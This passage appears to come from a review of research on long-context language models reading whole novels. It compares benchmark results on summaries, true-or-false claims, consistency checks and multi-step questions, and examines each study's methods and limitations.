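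With newer models, researchers have relied more on automatic scoring. *Attention Flows* (2026) covers models such as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but uses another model to align their summaries of 150 novels with the text. Fu and colleagues had models score the summaries and acknowledge that further validation by human experts would help. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), which deals with summaries in general, shows why human validation matters. Its automatic judge barely distinguished five systems on faithfulness, scoring them from 4.96 to 4.99 out of 5, while people gave the same systems 3.98 to 4.42, with GPT-5 at the top.

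Some of the human work now goes into building tests for automatic checkers. *LongNovel* (2026) contains 600 test summaries of Chinese novels and of chapters from English books, with source texts of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the summaries contain hallucinations. Two people validated 204 of them by comparing a faulty summary and a sound one with the source. The models tested as checkers include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers describe the task as challenging for current models. Many of the errors were deliberately inserted using a model, so the test does not measure how often the newest models make such errors when they summarise a novel themselves.

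## True-or-false tests on new novels

Every new summary contains new claims, so readers who check summaries have to start again whenever a new model comes out. A true-or-false test avoids this because people write the statements and determine the answers once, and researchers can then reuse them with any number of models. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) introduced such a test, NoCha (short for "a novel challenge"), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. The model receives a whole novel and one claim about it and has to decide whether the claim is true.

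### How NoCha works

Like Kim and colleagues, the researchers asked people which recent novels they had read. Their 23 readers covered 67 books, including 63 published in 2023 or 2024 and four classics. The books range from 49,000 to 336,000 tokens, with an average of 127,000. For each book, a reader wrote true statements about events or characters and made a false version of each by changing an important detail. In about 30 per cent of the 1,001 pairs, a model had written one of the two statements.

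The example on NoCha's website comes from *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett. In the true claim, a character called Nusis cannot work out what type of portal a key from Rona's wooden chest opens, despite her professional skills. The false claim is almost the same, except that she succeeds. In the novel, she fails because the object is really the cure for a poison and opens no portal.

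The model judges the two claims in separate prompts. Each prompt contains the book, followed by the claim, and an instruction to answer "false" if any part of the claim is wrong. The model writes a paragraph explaining its decision before it answers.

A model gets credit for a pair of claims only if it accepts the true one and rejects the false one. Random guessing would therefore score 25 per cent on average (1/2 × 1/2). A model that always answered "true" would judge half of the claims correctly but score zero.

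The rule is strict because a model can get a single claim right by luck or for a bad reason. For example, the narrator of the murder mystery *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect* hints early on at how the first victim will die. One model found these hints when it judged the true claim of a pair, but wrote that there were none when it judged the false claim.

### The scores of 2024

Karpinska and colleagues tested six commercial models and five open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table shows the results for the commercial models and for Command R, which scored highest among the open-weight models.

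| Model | Pairs right | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Pairs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 617 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% | 937 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% | 514 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 55.3% | 83.5% | 937 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% | 617 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 51.7% | 78.1% | 515 |
| Command R | 22.5% | 74.4% | 44.3% | 445 |
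| Coin toss | 25% | 50% | 50% | |

GPT-4o judged about 77 per cent of single claims correctly, but it got both claims right in only 55.8 per cent of pairs. Its usual mistake was to miss the difference between two nearly identical statements. It gave the same answer to both claims in 258 pairs, calling them both true 134 times and both false 124 times, and got both wrong in only 15.

Some models strongly favoured one answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both claims false in 398 of its 937 pairs, and some of these errors did not come from misreading the book. One true claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* describes a ghost called Clover as benevolent. Clover plays music to cheer the heroine up and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the ghost as helpful but labelled the claim false because the text never explicitly calls her benevolent. A shorter text would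 not necessarily prevent this kind of error in judgement.

All five open-weight models scored below chance on the pairs, from 3.9 to 22.5 per cent, but this does not mean that they judged individual claims less accurately than guessing would. Command R gave the same answer to both claims in 328 of its 445 pairs, while random guessing would do so about half the time. When its two answers differed, both were correct in 100 of 117 cases, so it could sometimes tell true from false, but much too rarely. The five models were weak by later standards, since three of them had fewer than four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

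Simple search tests had not predicted these results. GPT-4 Turbo found a single fact planted in 128,000 tokens of text 100 per cent of the time, and Command R found it 98 per cent of the time.

### What made a claim hard

For 121 of the pairs, readers noted how much of the book someone would need to judge the pair. One or two sentences were enough for 12 per cent of these pairs, 40 per cent needed a longer passage, and 48 per cent needed global reasoning. The six commercial models together scored 59.8 per cent on the pairs that needed only one or two sentences, 47.6 per cent on those that needed a longer passage, and 41.6 per cent on those that needed global reasoning.

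A good example of a claim that needs global reasoning is that Emily Sparrow, who disappeared in 1966 in Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, was pregnant with John's child. The chapters set in 1966 leave open which of two men is the father. Much later, in the present-day story, John tells a young woman, the daughter of Emily's baby, that he is her grandfather. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim on the grounds that the book never reveals who the father is. The model had the evidence in its context window but did not connect John's statement to the 1966 chapters.

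The three scores fall in the expected order, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the single-sentence figure comes from only 15 pairs and all 121 pairs come from eight books. Even so, 59.8 per cent is a poor result for claims that one or two sentences can settle. The decisive sentence in a novel looks much like the thousands around it, so it is harder to spot than a planted fact, which usually has nothing to do with the surrounding text.

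The models also did worse on books with invented worlds. They scored 56.4 per cent on historical fiction, 46.8 per cent on realistic fiction set after the Second World War and 38.8 per cent on speculative fiction such as fantasy. The order was the same for all six models. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that a model can use its general knowledge for stories set in the real world but has to get the rules of an invented world from the text. The speculative novels were also the longest, at 148,000 tokens on average. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the historical novels were longer than the realistic ones (133,000 tokens against 115,000) and the models still did better on them. Readers may also have written harder claims about the speculative novels.

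Four of the books were short story collections, which allowed a more direct test of length. Karpinska and colleagues gave the models the same claims twice, once with the whole collection (about 129,000 tokens) and once with only the relevant story (about 21,000 tokens). Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 percentage points lower with the whole collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had smaller but still substantial drops, while the Gemini models changed little on the two collections they did not refuse to process. This is good evidence that surplus text harmed some models of 2024. But a collection is ideal for splitting because each story can be understood without the others, whereas a novel's chapters depend on one another. The models also made many mistakes on the single stories.

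### Right answers with wrong explanations

Three of the researchers checked the explanations that accompanied the models' correct answers about seven books they knew. Claude 3 Opus gave a faulty explanation in 17 per cent of these cases, GPT-4o in 22 per cent, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 28 per cent, GPT-4 Turbo in 45 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 66 per cent. If the sample is typical, GPT-4o gave both a correct answer and a sound explanation for only about 60 per cent of all claims.

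The faulty explanations contain some of the same errors that readers find in summaries. GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about *Safe and Sound*, a thriller by Laura McHugh, but quoted a sentence in which one character grabs another by the neck. Neither the sentence nor the attack is in the book. Claude 3 Opus made a chronology error about *Assassin Eighteen*. It correctly accepted that two characters had the same dream, but said that their conversation followed a rescue that happens three parts later.

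In another case, GPT-4o judged a statement about *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect* correctly but gave false evidence for its verdict. It cited a bloodied handprint and a dripping murder weapon as early hints of how the first victim dies. The narrator mentions both only as typical ingredients of a mystery novel's prologue, and the victim dies of poison.

### How to read the scores

Karpinska and colleagues report a human score of 97.4 per cent, which counts single claims. They hired one new reader for each of six books, and these readers agreed with the existing answers on 148 of 152 claims. This score should be compared with GPT-4o's 77 per cent on single claims, not its 55.8 per cent on pairs. Counting pairs for the human readers too would make little difference to the conclusion. If the 152 claims formed 76 pairs, the four disagreements would fall in two to four of them, giving a human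 score of 95 to 97 per cent.

Each model was also tested only on the novels that fitted its context window. GPT-4o, with a window of 128,000 tokens, was not given the longer ones. The Gemini 1.5 models could take all of the novels but refused to answer in about 48 per cent of cases, probably because of copyright. Karpinska and colleagues therefore also compared the six commercial models on 354 pairs that all six had judged. The ranking stayed the same. GPT-4o scored 58.2 per cent, or 51.0 per cent when it was given only excerpts found by keyword search.

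NoCha also tests a narrower skill than summarising a novel. Each claim identifies the characters and events to look for, whereas a model writing a summary has to choose them itself, so the test can't detect omissions. The task is closest to fact-checking, and the results fit those of Kim and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models were also poor at checking summaries.

### Backstories that the novel may rule out

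A model can sometimes verify a claim about a novel by finding a passage with similar wording, or from memory if the book was in its training data. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tries to block both shortcuts by asking about events that are not in the book. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o were used to invent earlier lives for supporting characters in 13 novels, including *Rebecca* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The tested model must decide whether each invented episode is consistent with the novel.

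In one episode, Faria, the learned old prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, enters the University of Bologna at 12 and deciphers an alchemist's manuscript. This is consistent, because nothing in the novel contradicts it and it suits the character. In another, he goes to Goa as a Jesuit, where he studies an Indian medical text and lays the foundation for his knowledge of poisons. The annotators marked this as a contradiction because Faria never shows such knowledge in the novel and does not speak Hindi. A reader has to know all of Faria's scenes to reach that verdict.

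Four people who had read the books several times judged the 795 episodes, spending about ten minutes on each. They found 434 consistent and 361 contradictory. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78 out of 1, which is good for a task with so much room for interpretation. Yu and colleagues report that 88 per cent of the cases need evidence from more than one part of the book. That is the share left after removing the 94 episodes that a single detail contradicts, so it seems to include consistent episodes that have little to do with the plot.

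Three other readers then judged 100 of the episodes. The table compares these readers with some of the models. A model that guessed would score about 50 per cent. The right-hand column counts only correct answers whose reasoning people judged sound.

| | What it could consult | Right answer | Right answer, sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | The book | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing | 69% | 43% |
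| DeepSeek-R1 | Nothing | 65% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retrieved passages | 66% | 47% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | The web | 63% | 51% |

Yu and colleagues report that humans beat the best model by more than 15 points in F1 score, which balances missed cases of each kind against false alarms. Humans scored 81.7 on the 100 episodes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.1 on the full set. In plain accuracy, the gap is 13 points. The gap in sound reasoning is much larger, at 28 points for Deep Research, a service that searches the web and writes reports, and 32 or more for the others. As in NoCha, many correct answers were based on bad reasoning.

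PRELUDE offers limited evidence about whole-book input because no model received a whole novel. The models worked either from memory or from 40 retrieved passages totaling about 20,000 tokens. The novels average 408,000 tokens, so the passages covered only about a twentieth of a typical book. The human readers knew the novels well and could consult them, so part of the gap between them and the models may reflect missing text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose context window could hold more than twice the length of an average novel in the set, did worse with the passages than from memory. Yu and colleagues observed that models with retrieved passages tended to reject too much and to seize on minor or debatable inconsistencies, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done with the ghost.

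### The same story at different lengths

Fiction.liveBench measures more directly how well models answer questions as a story gets longer. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, the test has 36 questions about 30 stories from Fiction.live, a website where people write and discuss stories. Its makers cut each story to several lengths, the shortest of which keeps little more than the details needed for the answer. The questions require a model to follow the order of events, understand what characters know and infer what the text only implies. Because the question stays the same, a lower score on a longer version is probably due to the additional text.

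The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* that o3 was the first model to score 100 per cent at 128,000 tokens, about the length of an average novel. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6 per cent. The Decoder later reported that o3's score fell sharply at 192,000 tokens, while a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90 per cent. o3's score may have fallen because a 192,000-token story left very little room for the model's "thinking" text in its 200,000-token window.

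With only 36 questions, one answer moves a score by about three percentage points. A model that would get 8 per cent of such questions wrong in the long run still has about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. At 128,000 tokens, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by three or four questions. But chance cannot explain the improvement over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the longest input on which leading models still reach 80 per cent accuracy grew about 250-fold in nine months on Fiction.liveBench and a search test with several planted items.

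The same survey warns that models still accept much longer texts than they can use. It cites studies published in 2025, which cover older models and mostly other kinds of text.

### Which early failures have gone

The leading models no longer fail merely because a text is as long as a novel. The best evidence is *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 103 complete novels in English and Chinese, some of them close to a million tokens long. A model wrote the questions with the help of Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. Du and colleagues then removed every question that any of four strong models could answer without the book, which left 1,124. Unlike the claims in NoCha, these questions require the model to produce an answer, so guessing almost never works.

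| Model | Correct answers with the whole novel |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate on the longest novels as on the shortest, while the other three models became less accurate as the novels got longer. A perfect reader would probably score about 95 per cent, since Du and colleagues found faults in five of 100 questions and answers they checked by hand. All four models date from the first half of 2025, so the scores very likely understate what Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 can do. However, questions drawn from encyclopedia articles tend to be about major events, which are easier to find than the implied relationships in NoCha.

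The mass refusals have also stopped, at least in this test, even though the collection includes novels under copyright. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered four fifths of the questions, which it could not have done if it had still refused nearly half of the requests.

NoCha is harder to use as a measure of progress. Its makers keep most of the claims private so that developers cannot train models on them, and they have to add new books as old ones enter training data. In November 2024 they added 164 pairs from 13 books, according to NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*. The public sample covers only classic novels. Yu and colleagues say that models have largely solved this sample, but their own figures suggest that models remember the novels from training. GPT-4o judged 80 per cent of the sample's claims correctly without seeing the text, and only 74 per cent with retrieved passages.

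Small models that people can run on their own computers still do poorly. In *ClueWeaver* (2026), the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B scored 49.5 per cent on NoCha claims, which is no better than guessing if the figure counts single claims. However, the researchers cut its input to about 30,000 tokens, so it cannot have received most of an average novel.

It is less clear whether the newest models still give bad reasons for right answers, because the checks by Karpinska and Yu and their colleagues cover models that are now more than a year old. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) gives some reason to expect improvement. It uses cases from a detective board game, in which players receive the evidence bit by bit and answer open questions. During nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5 per cent. Roughly half of the gain came when models that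 reason before they answer appeared. Models did worse on the longer cases, even though the longest has only about 4,000 words, less than one and a half average chapters of a novel. That fits easily in a context window of a million tokens, so the limit in these cases must lie in the reasoning.

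## Experiments that compare a whole novel with its chapters

Hamilton and colleagues measured the effect of length by comparing each model's answers about a whole novel with its answers about the separate chapters. Their test, called TLDM after the paper's title, *Too Long, Didn't Model*, covers summaries (the first section gave some of these scores), characters' locations and the passing of time. The paper appeared in a workshop's proceedings in March 2026, but the seven models it tested are from early 2025.

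### How TLDM works

In each of the three tasks, software combines a model's answers for the chapters into one answer for the whole book, which serves as the standard.

| Task | What the model has to do | How the chapter answers become one answer | How software compares the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Write one sentence per chapter | Put the sentences one after another | Similarity in meaning |
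| Locations | List each character's last known location | Keep the latest location recorded for each character | Overlap between the lists, and similarity in meaning |
| Elapsed time | Estimate how much time passes in the story | Add up the estimates | Size of the difference relative to the total |

The highest score, 1, means the whole-book answer fully agrees with the combined chapter answers. Nobody had to write or check correct answers, so the researchers could cover forty novels for about $600 in computing. Most of the novels are obscure, so the models are less likely to have known them well from training.

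One of the shortest works, Anthony Trollope's *Christmas at Thompson Hall*, illustrates the scoring. Mrs Brown, who is staying at a Paris hotel, goes looking for mustard at night to treat her husband's sore throat. She returns to the wrong room and puts the mustard plaster on another man. GPT-4.1's chapter-by-chapter summary calls him a stranger at this point, presumably because the chapter doesn't name him. With all five chapters in its prompt, the model calls him Mr Jones, a name it could take from later in the story. Both sentences are accurate, and the one with the name is more informative, but the difference can only lower the score.

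### Summaries, locations and time

The seven models performed about equally well on books of up to 64,000 tokens, but their scores diverged on longer ones. GPT-4.1's summary score stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 at every length, and Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.0 Flash also held up well. DeepSeek V3's score fell from 0.75 to 0.30 as the books got longer, and Gemma 3 27b's fell to 0.16.

Gemma's summaries of the longer books scored lower than summaries randomly paired with the wrong novel. A few missing scenes cannot explain a score that low. The model probably often returned text that was hardly a plot summary. DeepSeek V3's score may have fallen partly because the longest books did not fit in its context window. Hamilton and colleagues list that window as a million tokens, but DeepSeek's own technical report gives 128,000.

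The location scores were low even for short books and close to zero for long ones, but the scoring probably exaggerates how badly the models lost track of characters. One part of the score is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Suppose the chapter answers record 60 characters, including minor ones such as innkeepers and coachmen, and the whole-book answer lists only the 20 who matter, all in the right place. The similarity is 20 divided by 60, or 0.33, although the whole-book answer contains no mistake. The prompt also told the models to be brief, and longer books have more minor characters, so a sensible short list would score lower for a longer book.

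The time scores, by contrast, averaged roughly 0.8 to 0.9 across the models in every version of the experiment, including one in which the models received only the title and author. If a model can get the same score without the book, the score does not measure how well it used the book. The standard is also doubtful, because adding up the chapters misses any time that passes between them and counts the same evening twice if two chapters describe it from different points of view. A model with the whole novel could notice that the story starts one autumn and ends the next, but it would get a lower score for this better estimate.

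### The claim about 64,000 tokens

In their abstract, Hamilton and colleagues conclude that none of the seven models retains a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. But GPT-4.1's summary scores did not fall at all, and the researchers describe Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reliable at all lengths for both summaries and time. The claim holds only in the sense that no model did well on all three tasks. It depends on the location task, where the models already did badly and showed little understanding on short books.

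The results show only that several models of early 2025, most of them open-weight, became much less consistent once a book passed 64,000 tokens, while at least three could still summarise longer books about as consistently as short ones. Hamilton and colleagues report that performance on long texts improves linearly with model size. That is hard to establish from seven models, since OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek V3, the largest of the open-weight models, lost more than half of its summary score.

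None of the seven models wrote out its reasoning before answering. Qwen 3 32b can do so, but the researchers switched this off to make the comparison fair. TLDM is therefore a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026, which usually do reason first.

### Five ways to present the same novel

Hamilton and colleagues also varied the text they gave the models. They also set each task for the first quarter, half and three quarters of the chapters and for the whole book, so a model often had to ignore a large part of its prompt.

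| What the model received | Effect on the average scores |
|---|---|
| The whole novel, unchanged | (basis for comparison) |
| Only the title and author | Summaries about a third lower, locations near zero, time unchanged |
| Each chapter in its own message | Little consistent effect |
| The novel cut to the chapters in question | Higher, especially for long books and short parts |
| The chapters in random order | Summaries and locations lower when the task covered only part of the book, no consistent effect on time |

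The clearest evidence in TLDM that surplus text harms performance comes from cutting the text. For a task about the first 12 chapters of a 48-chapter novel, the cut removes 36 chapters that the model doesn't need and leaves the task, the relevant chapters and the standard unchanged. Karpinska and colleagues found something similar when they replaced a whole collection of stories with the one relevant story, but TLDM extends the finding to continuous novels.

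Cutting the text also keeps the model from summarizing past the requested chapters. If a model with the whole book carries on to chapter 15, its answer departs from the standard even if it contains no comprehension errors. The study does not separate this effect from the effect on comprehension, but for someone who wants a summary of the first 12 chapters, either is a good reason to leave out the rest.

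The amount of text that a model has to use seems to matter, as well as the amount of surplus text. The gap between the shortest and longest novels was widest when the task covered every chapter, so the prompt contained no surplus. Cutting the text can't reduce the amount a model has to use unless the task can also be divided.

The result for sending chapters as separate messages has the most practical use, because the setup is much like pasting a novel into a chat one chapter at a time and then asking a question. Hamilton and colleagues thought explicit boundaries might help the models find their way through a long input, but the effect was small and inconsistent. One reason may be that the novels already had clear chapter headings. A more basic reason is that all the chapters are still in the context window when the model answers, so its attention has to be divided among them.

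Marking the chapters is therefore different from processing them separately. In the Story Ribbons pipeline, each request contains the text of only one chapter, so the model does not have to process the other forty at the same time. To get the same effect in a chat app, a user would have to start a new conversation for every chapter. Numbering the lines does not have this effect, because it does not shorten a whole-book prompt.

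Shuffling hurt results most when the task covered only part of the book, presumably because the model then had to collect the first 12 chapters from across the whole prompt. But when GPT-4.1 was given the five chapters of *Christmas at Thompson Hall* in random order, it put the events back in sequence, from the search for mustard to the reunion at Thompson Hall. The chapter numbers probably helped, and five chapters are much easier to sort than forty.

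When given only the title and author, the models kept about two thirds of their summary score. Part of this may come from memorised knowledge, which a later section discusses. But any two plot summaries have something in common, and titles such as *The Romance of a Christmas Card* and *Tom Swift and His Undersea Search* make the kind of story easy to guess.

### Inconsistency and error

TLDM treats the chapter answers as correct, although they come from the same model as the whole-book answers. Hamilton and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. A disagreement shows that a model was inconsistent, but not which of its answers was wrong. A model's score therefore falls if it misreads a chapter on its own but gets it right with the whole book, and rises if it makes the same mistake both times.

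Chapter answers also contain errors, as the invented quotations in the Story Ribbons test showed. An isolated chapter can mislead a model about who someone is or why a scene matters. The standard is probably best for the summaries, since summarizing 3,700 tokens of text in one sentence is easy. It is weaker for locations and time, where the software has to combine the answers.

Similarity in meaning is also a coarse measure. If a 40-sentence summary contained an invented duel and put two events in the wrong order, its score would barely change, because almost everything in it would still match the standard. GPT-4.1's steady 0.80 therefore shows only that its summaries of longer novels were no less similar to its chapter summaries. They may still have contained hallucinations, omissions or chronology errors. The collapse of Gemma 3 27b, however, is too large for any fault in the standard to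 explain. Summaries written by people would be a more reliable standard.

### Questions with one to four steps

*NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids a model-specific standard by using questions with fixed answers. It draws on 83 novels from Project Gutenberg, all longer than 128,000 tokens, and varies the length of the excerpt and the number of paragraphs a model has to combine.

The researchers picked a paragraph that mentions an important character, place or object, and GPT-4o wrote a question about it. They then added another paragraph with the same keyword, and GPT-4o rewrote the question so that it needed both. They used up to four such steps and made 1,000 questions for each number of steps. Each tested model received a continuous excerpt of 64,000, 96,000 or 128,000 tokens that contained all the paragraphs, and GPT-4.1 graded its answers. Without any text, the models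 answered between 1 and 7 per cent of a sample of the questions, so memory was not much help.

The table gives the average score of the seven models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1.

| Text in the prompt | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant paragraphs | 94.2% | 93.8% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| Excerpt of 64,000 tokens | 86.4% | 79.5% | 77.1% | 73.8% |
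| Excerpt of 96,000 tokens | 83.5% | 76.5% | 74.7% | 71.9% |
| Excerpt of 128,000 tokens | 81.7% | 73.5% | 72.0% | 68.9% |
| Seven passages found by search | 54.7% | 49.8% | 47.2% | 43.8% |

When the models were given only the relevant paragraphs, which averaged at most about 900 tokens, the number of reasoning steps made almost no difference to their scores. In a long excerpt, going from one step to four lowered their scores by about 13 percentage points. The models could therefore combine four pieces of evidence, but they did so less reliably when the evidence was spread through a long text.

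Most of the loss occurred by 64,000 tokens. On four-step questions, accuracy fell 19 points between the bare paragraphs and the shortest excerpt, and only five more when the excerpt doubled in length. These results don't support the idea of a threshold at 64,000 tokens, but the test can't show where the decline begins because it has no excerpts between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Better models' scores fell less when the text was longer. On one-step questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newer and larger model, went from 96.8 per cent with the relevant paragraph to 92.3 per cent with a 64,000-token excerpt. GPT-4o mini, the model behind most of Story Ribbons, went from 92.3 to 75.5 per cent. The Harvard team gave no such evidence for its remark about whole stories. The excerpt filled only half of GPT-4o mini's context window, and the answers were a few words long, so neither the size of the window nor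 the limit on output can explain the drop.

### Doubts about the questions

Some questions may need less evidence than their number of steps suggests. If a model had to find four separate paragraphs and found each one 82 per cent of the time, the success rate on one-step questions, it would find all four only 45 per cent of the time. The actual score at 128,000 tokens was 69 per cent. Finding one paragraph may help a model find the next, but some questions can probably be answered from fewer paragraphs than intended.

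One of the published example questions supports this suspicion. It asks why Starbuck, and not Queequeg, secured Captain Ahab's rope when the crew of *Moby-Dick* hoisted Ahab up to look for the whale. The question is based on three paragraphs from different scenes. Two of them describe Starbuck and Queequeg among a herd of whales, and they share names with the rope scene but do not explain it. Ten student validators judged that about 95 per cent of the questions needed exactly the intended number of steps. That figure seems too high if many of the questions are like this one.

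A question can also become ambiguous when the text gets longer. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the chosen paragraphs alone, and the validators checked them against those paragraphs, not the full excerpts. "What did she find in the attic?" has one answer if the prompt contains one attic scene, but a 128,000-token excerpt may contain three. Ambiguous questions may therefore explain some of the drop in performance between the bare paragraphs and the excerpts.

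The filtering is also unclear. Gupta and colleagues report discarding every question that any model missed when given only the relevant paragraphs. The weakest model missed about 91 of the 1,000 one-step questions, so they should have removed at least that many, but they removed 37. This discrepancy would not change the main pattern, since the differences between short and long prompts are much larger, but it makes differences of a few points hard to trust.

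### How the models failed

Gupta and colleagues describe four kinds of mistake on the four-step questions. A model may use three clues but leave out the last, such as a sentry's confession that confirms a betrayal. It may find only some of the items, for example three of four malfunctions in a telescope. It may credit an act to the wrong person, for example by saying that Sir Percival secured a bridge when Sir Galahad did. Or it may include a vivid but irrelevant detail, such as a crimson sunset in a list of omens that foretold a flood.

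The missing clues and malfunctions are small-scale omissions, while the wrong knight is a hallucination. The sunset could be either, because the answer gives a false omen in place of the true one. None is a chronology error, but the questions rarely seem to ask about order. Gupta and colleagues give one example of each kind and no counts, so readers can't tell which kind is most common or whether length makes some kinds more frequent than others.

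### When the relevant part is known

In both studies, models did better without the text they didn't need. A newer experiment suggests that this still held for a strong model in 2026. *Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues, 2026) uses 176 questions about five serialised books that are not public. Each question, such as when a character learned a secret or whether an event came before the scene that revealed it, needs evidence from at least two chapters. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 correctly when it received only the necessary chapters. It did far worse when it received every chapter up to that point in the story, about 80,000 tokens, which is less than an average novel.

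The perfect score is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. A Claude model checked the questions and answers when they built the test, which probably removed any question that Claude could not answer from the right chapters. The scoring also requires an answer to include at least half of the important words in the reference answer, so it can fail a correct answer that is worded differently. The researchers work for PocketFM, an audio fiction company, and were developing a memory system for writers as an alternative to long prompts. Still, the same model answered the same questions with and without the surplus chapters, so the large drop should be taken seriously.

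These experiments all rely on knowing beforehand which part of the book matters. When software has to find that part, the advantage of using it alone can disappear. In the bottom row of the NovelHopQA table, a search program picked seven 350-token passages from the novel. Accuracy was about 25 points lower than with a 128,000-token excerpt, mainly because the search often missed a needed paragraph or returned the paragraphs without the surrounding story. Du and colleagues made the same comparison on complete novels with 12 models. They report that models could do much better with the full text than with a simple search, although letting the model direct its own searches removed much of search's weakness.

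Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, tested newer models on 426 NovelHopQA questions, using the complete book instead of an excerpt. GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered 75.8 per cent correctly with the book in its prompt and 43.4 per cent when it had to search. GPT-5.5 reached only 54.0 per cent with the book, but it was scored on at most 100 questions, and its input was limited to 232,000 tokens, so it may not have received all of the longer novels. These scores can't be compared with those of Gupta and colleagues, because the texts were longer and a different model graded the answers.

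GLM-5.3's low score with search does not rule out reading in parts. On another set of questions about novels, it scored 72 per cent with or without search. When the model's small context window filled up during a search, the software replaced the earlier steps with the model's own notes and kept only the steps after the latest note in full. GLM-5.3 almost never took usable notes. Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to take such notes, and it answered 72.8 per cent of the NovelHopQA questions correctly without ever holding more than 20,000 tokens at once. Unlike GLM-5.3's training, its training included other questions from the same collection.

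## Which chapters summaries cover, and in what order

Omissions are hard to count because no novel comes with a list of the events that a summary must include. Hamilton and colleagues got around this by comparing each model with its own chapter summaries. *Attention Flows*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, instead compares nine models' summaries of 150 novels with the plot summaries that people wrote for Wikipedia. It traces every sentence to the chapters it describes, to show which parts of a book a summary covers and roughly in what order. The models include GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the best available in early 2026.

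### How the matching works

The novels are all out of copyright in the United States and range from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to *Ulysses*. They average 32 chapters and 147,000 tokens. The longest has 488,000 tokens, and the researchers chose only models with context windows of more than 500,000 tokens, so every model could take in any of the books whole.

Each model summarised each novel four times, using a different prompt each time. Two prompts contained the full text, and two gave only the title and author. One prompt of each kind also included Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries. The prompts without the text show how much a model can write from memory, and therefore what having the text adds.

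The researchers matched summary sentences to chapters using GPT-OSS 120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each prompt contained a complete summary with numbered sentences and one chapter of the novel. The model classified each sentence by whether it describes an event in that chapter, so a sentence could match several chapters or none. The researchers left the full novel out of the prompt because they feared it would trigger the failures they were studying, so their own measurements depend on splitting the text.

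Two people also matched sentences from the Wikipedia summaries of four novels to chapters by hand. Against their 172 matches, GPT-OSS 120b had an F1 score of 80 out of 100, which corresponds to roughly one wrong match in five and one missed match in five. A simple comparison of the words in each sentence and chapter scored 22. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 88, but GPT-OSS 120b was much cheaper to run on 5,550 summaries.

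With this error rate, a difference of a few percentage points between two models means little. The errors matter less for larger differences, as long as they are about equally common in human and model summaries. Nobody checked this, because the hand-matched summaries all came from Wikipedia. Most of the models write sentences that cover more chapters than human sentences do, which may make the models' sentences harder to match.

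### Skipped chapters

The table shows how many chapters a summary left out and how many of its sentences described no chapter. The models' figures are averages over all four prompts.

| Writer | Sentences per summary | Chapters skipped | Sentences that match no chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 39 | 22% | 9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 49 | 17% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 24% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15 | 29% | 4% |
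| Llama 4 Scout | 55 | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 (35b) | 20 | 36% | 15% |
| Qwen 3.5 (27b) | 19 | 38% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7b) | 9 | 43% | 19% |
| GLM 4 (9b) | 13 | 44% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9b) | 19 | 45% | 27% |

Half of the summaries behind each model's figures came from prompts without the book, so the table understates how well models do when given the whole book. Across the nine models, summaries skipped 27 per cent of the chapters when the prompt contained the full text and 42 per cent when it gave only the title. The 27 per cent is only five points above the editors' rate, even though the average includes several small models. GPT 5.4 skipped fewer chapters than the editors, although it wrote half of its summaries without the text.

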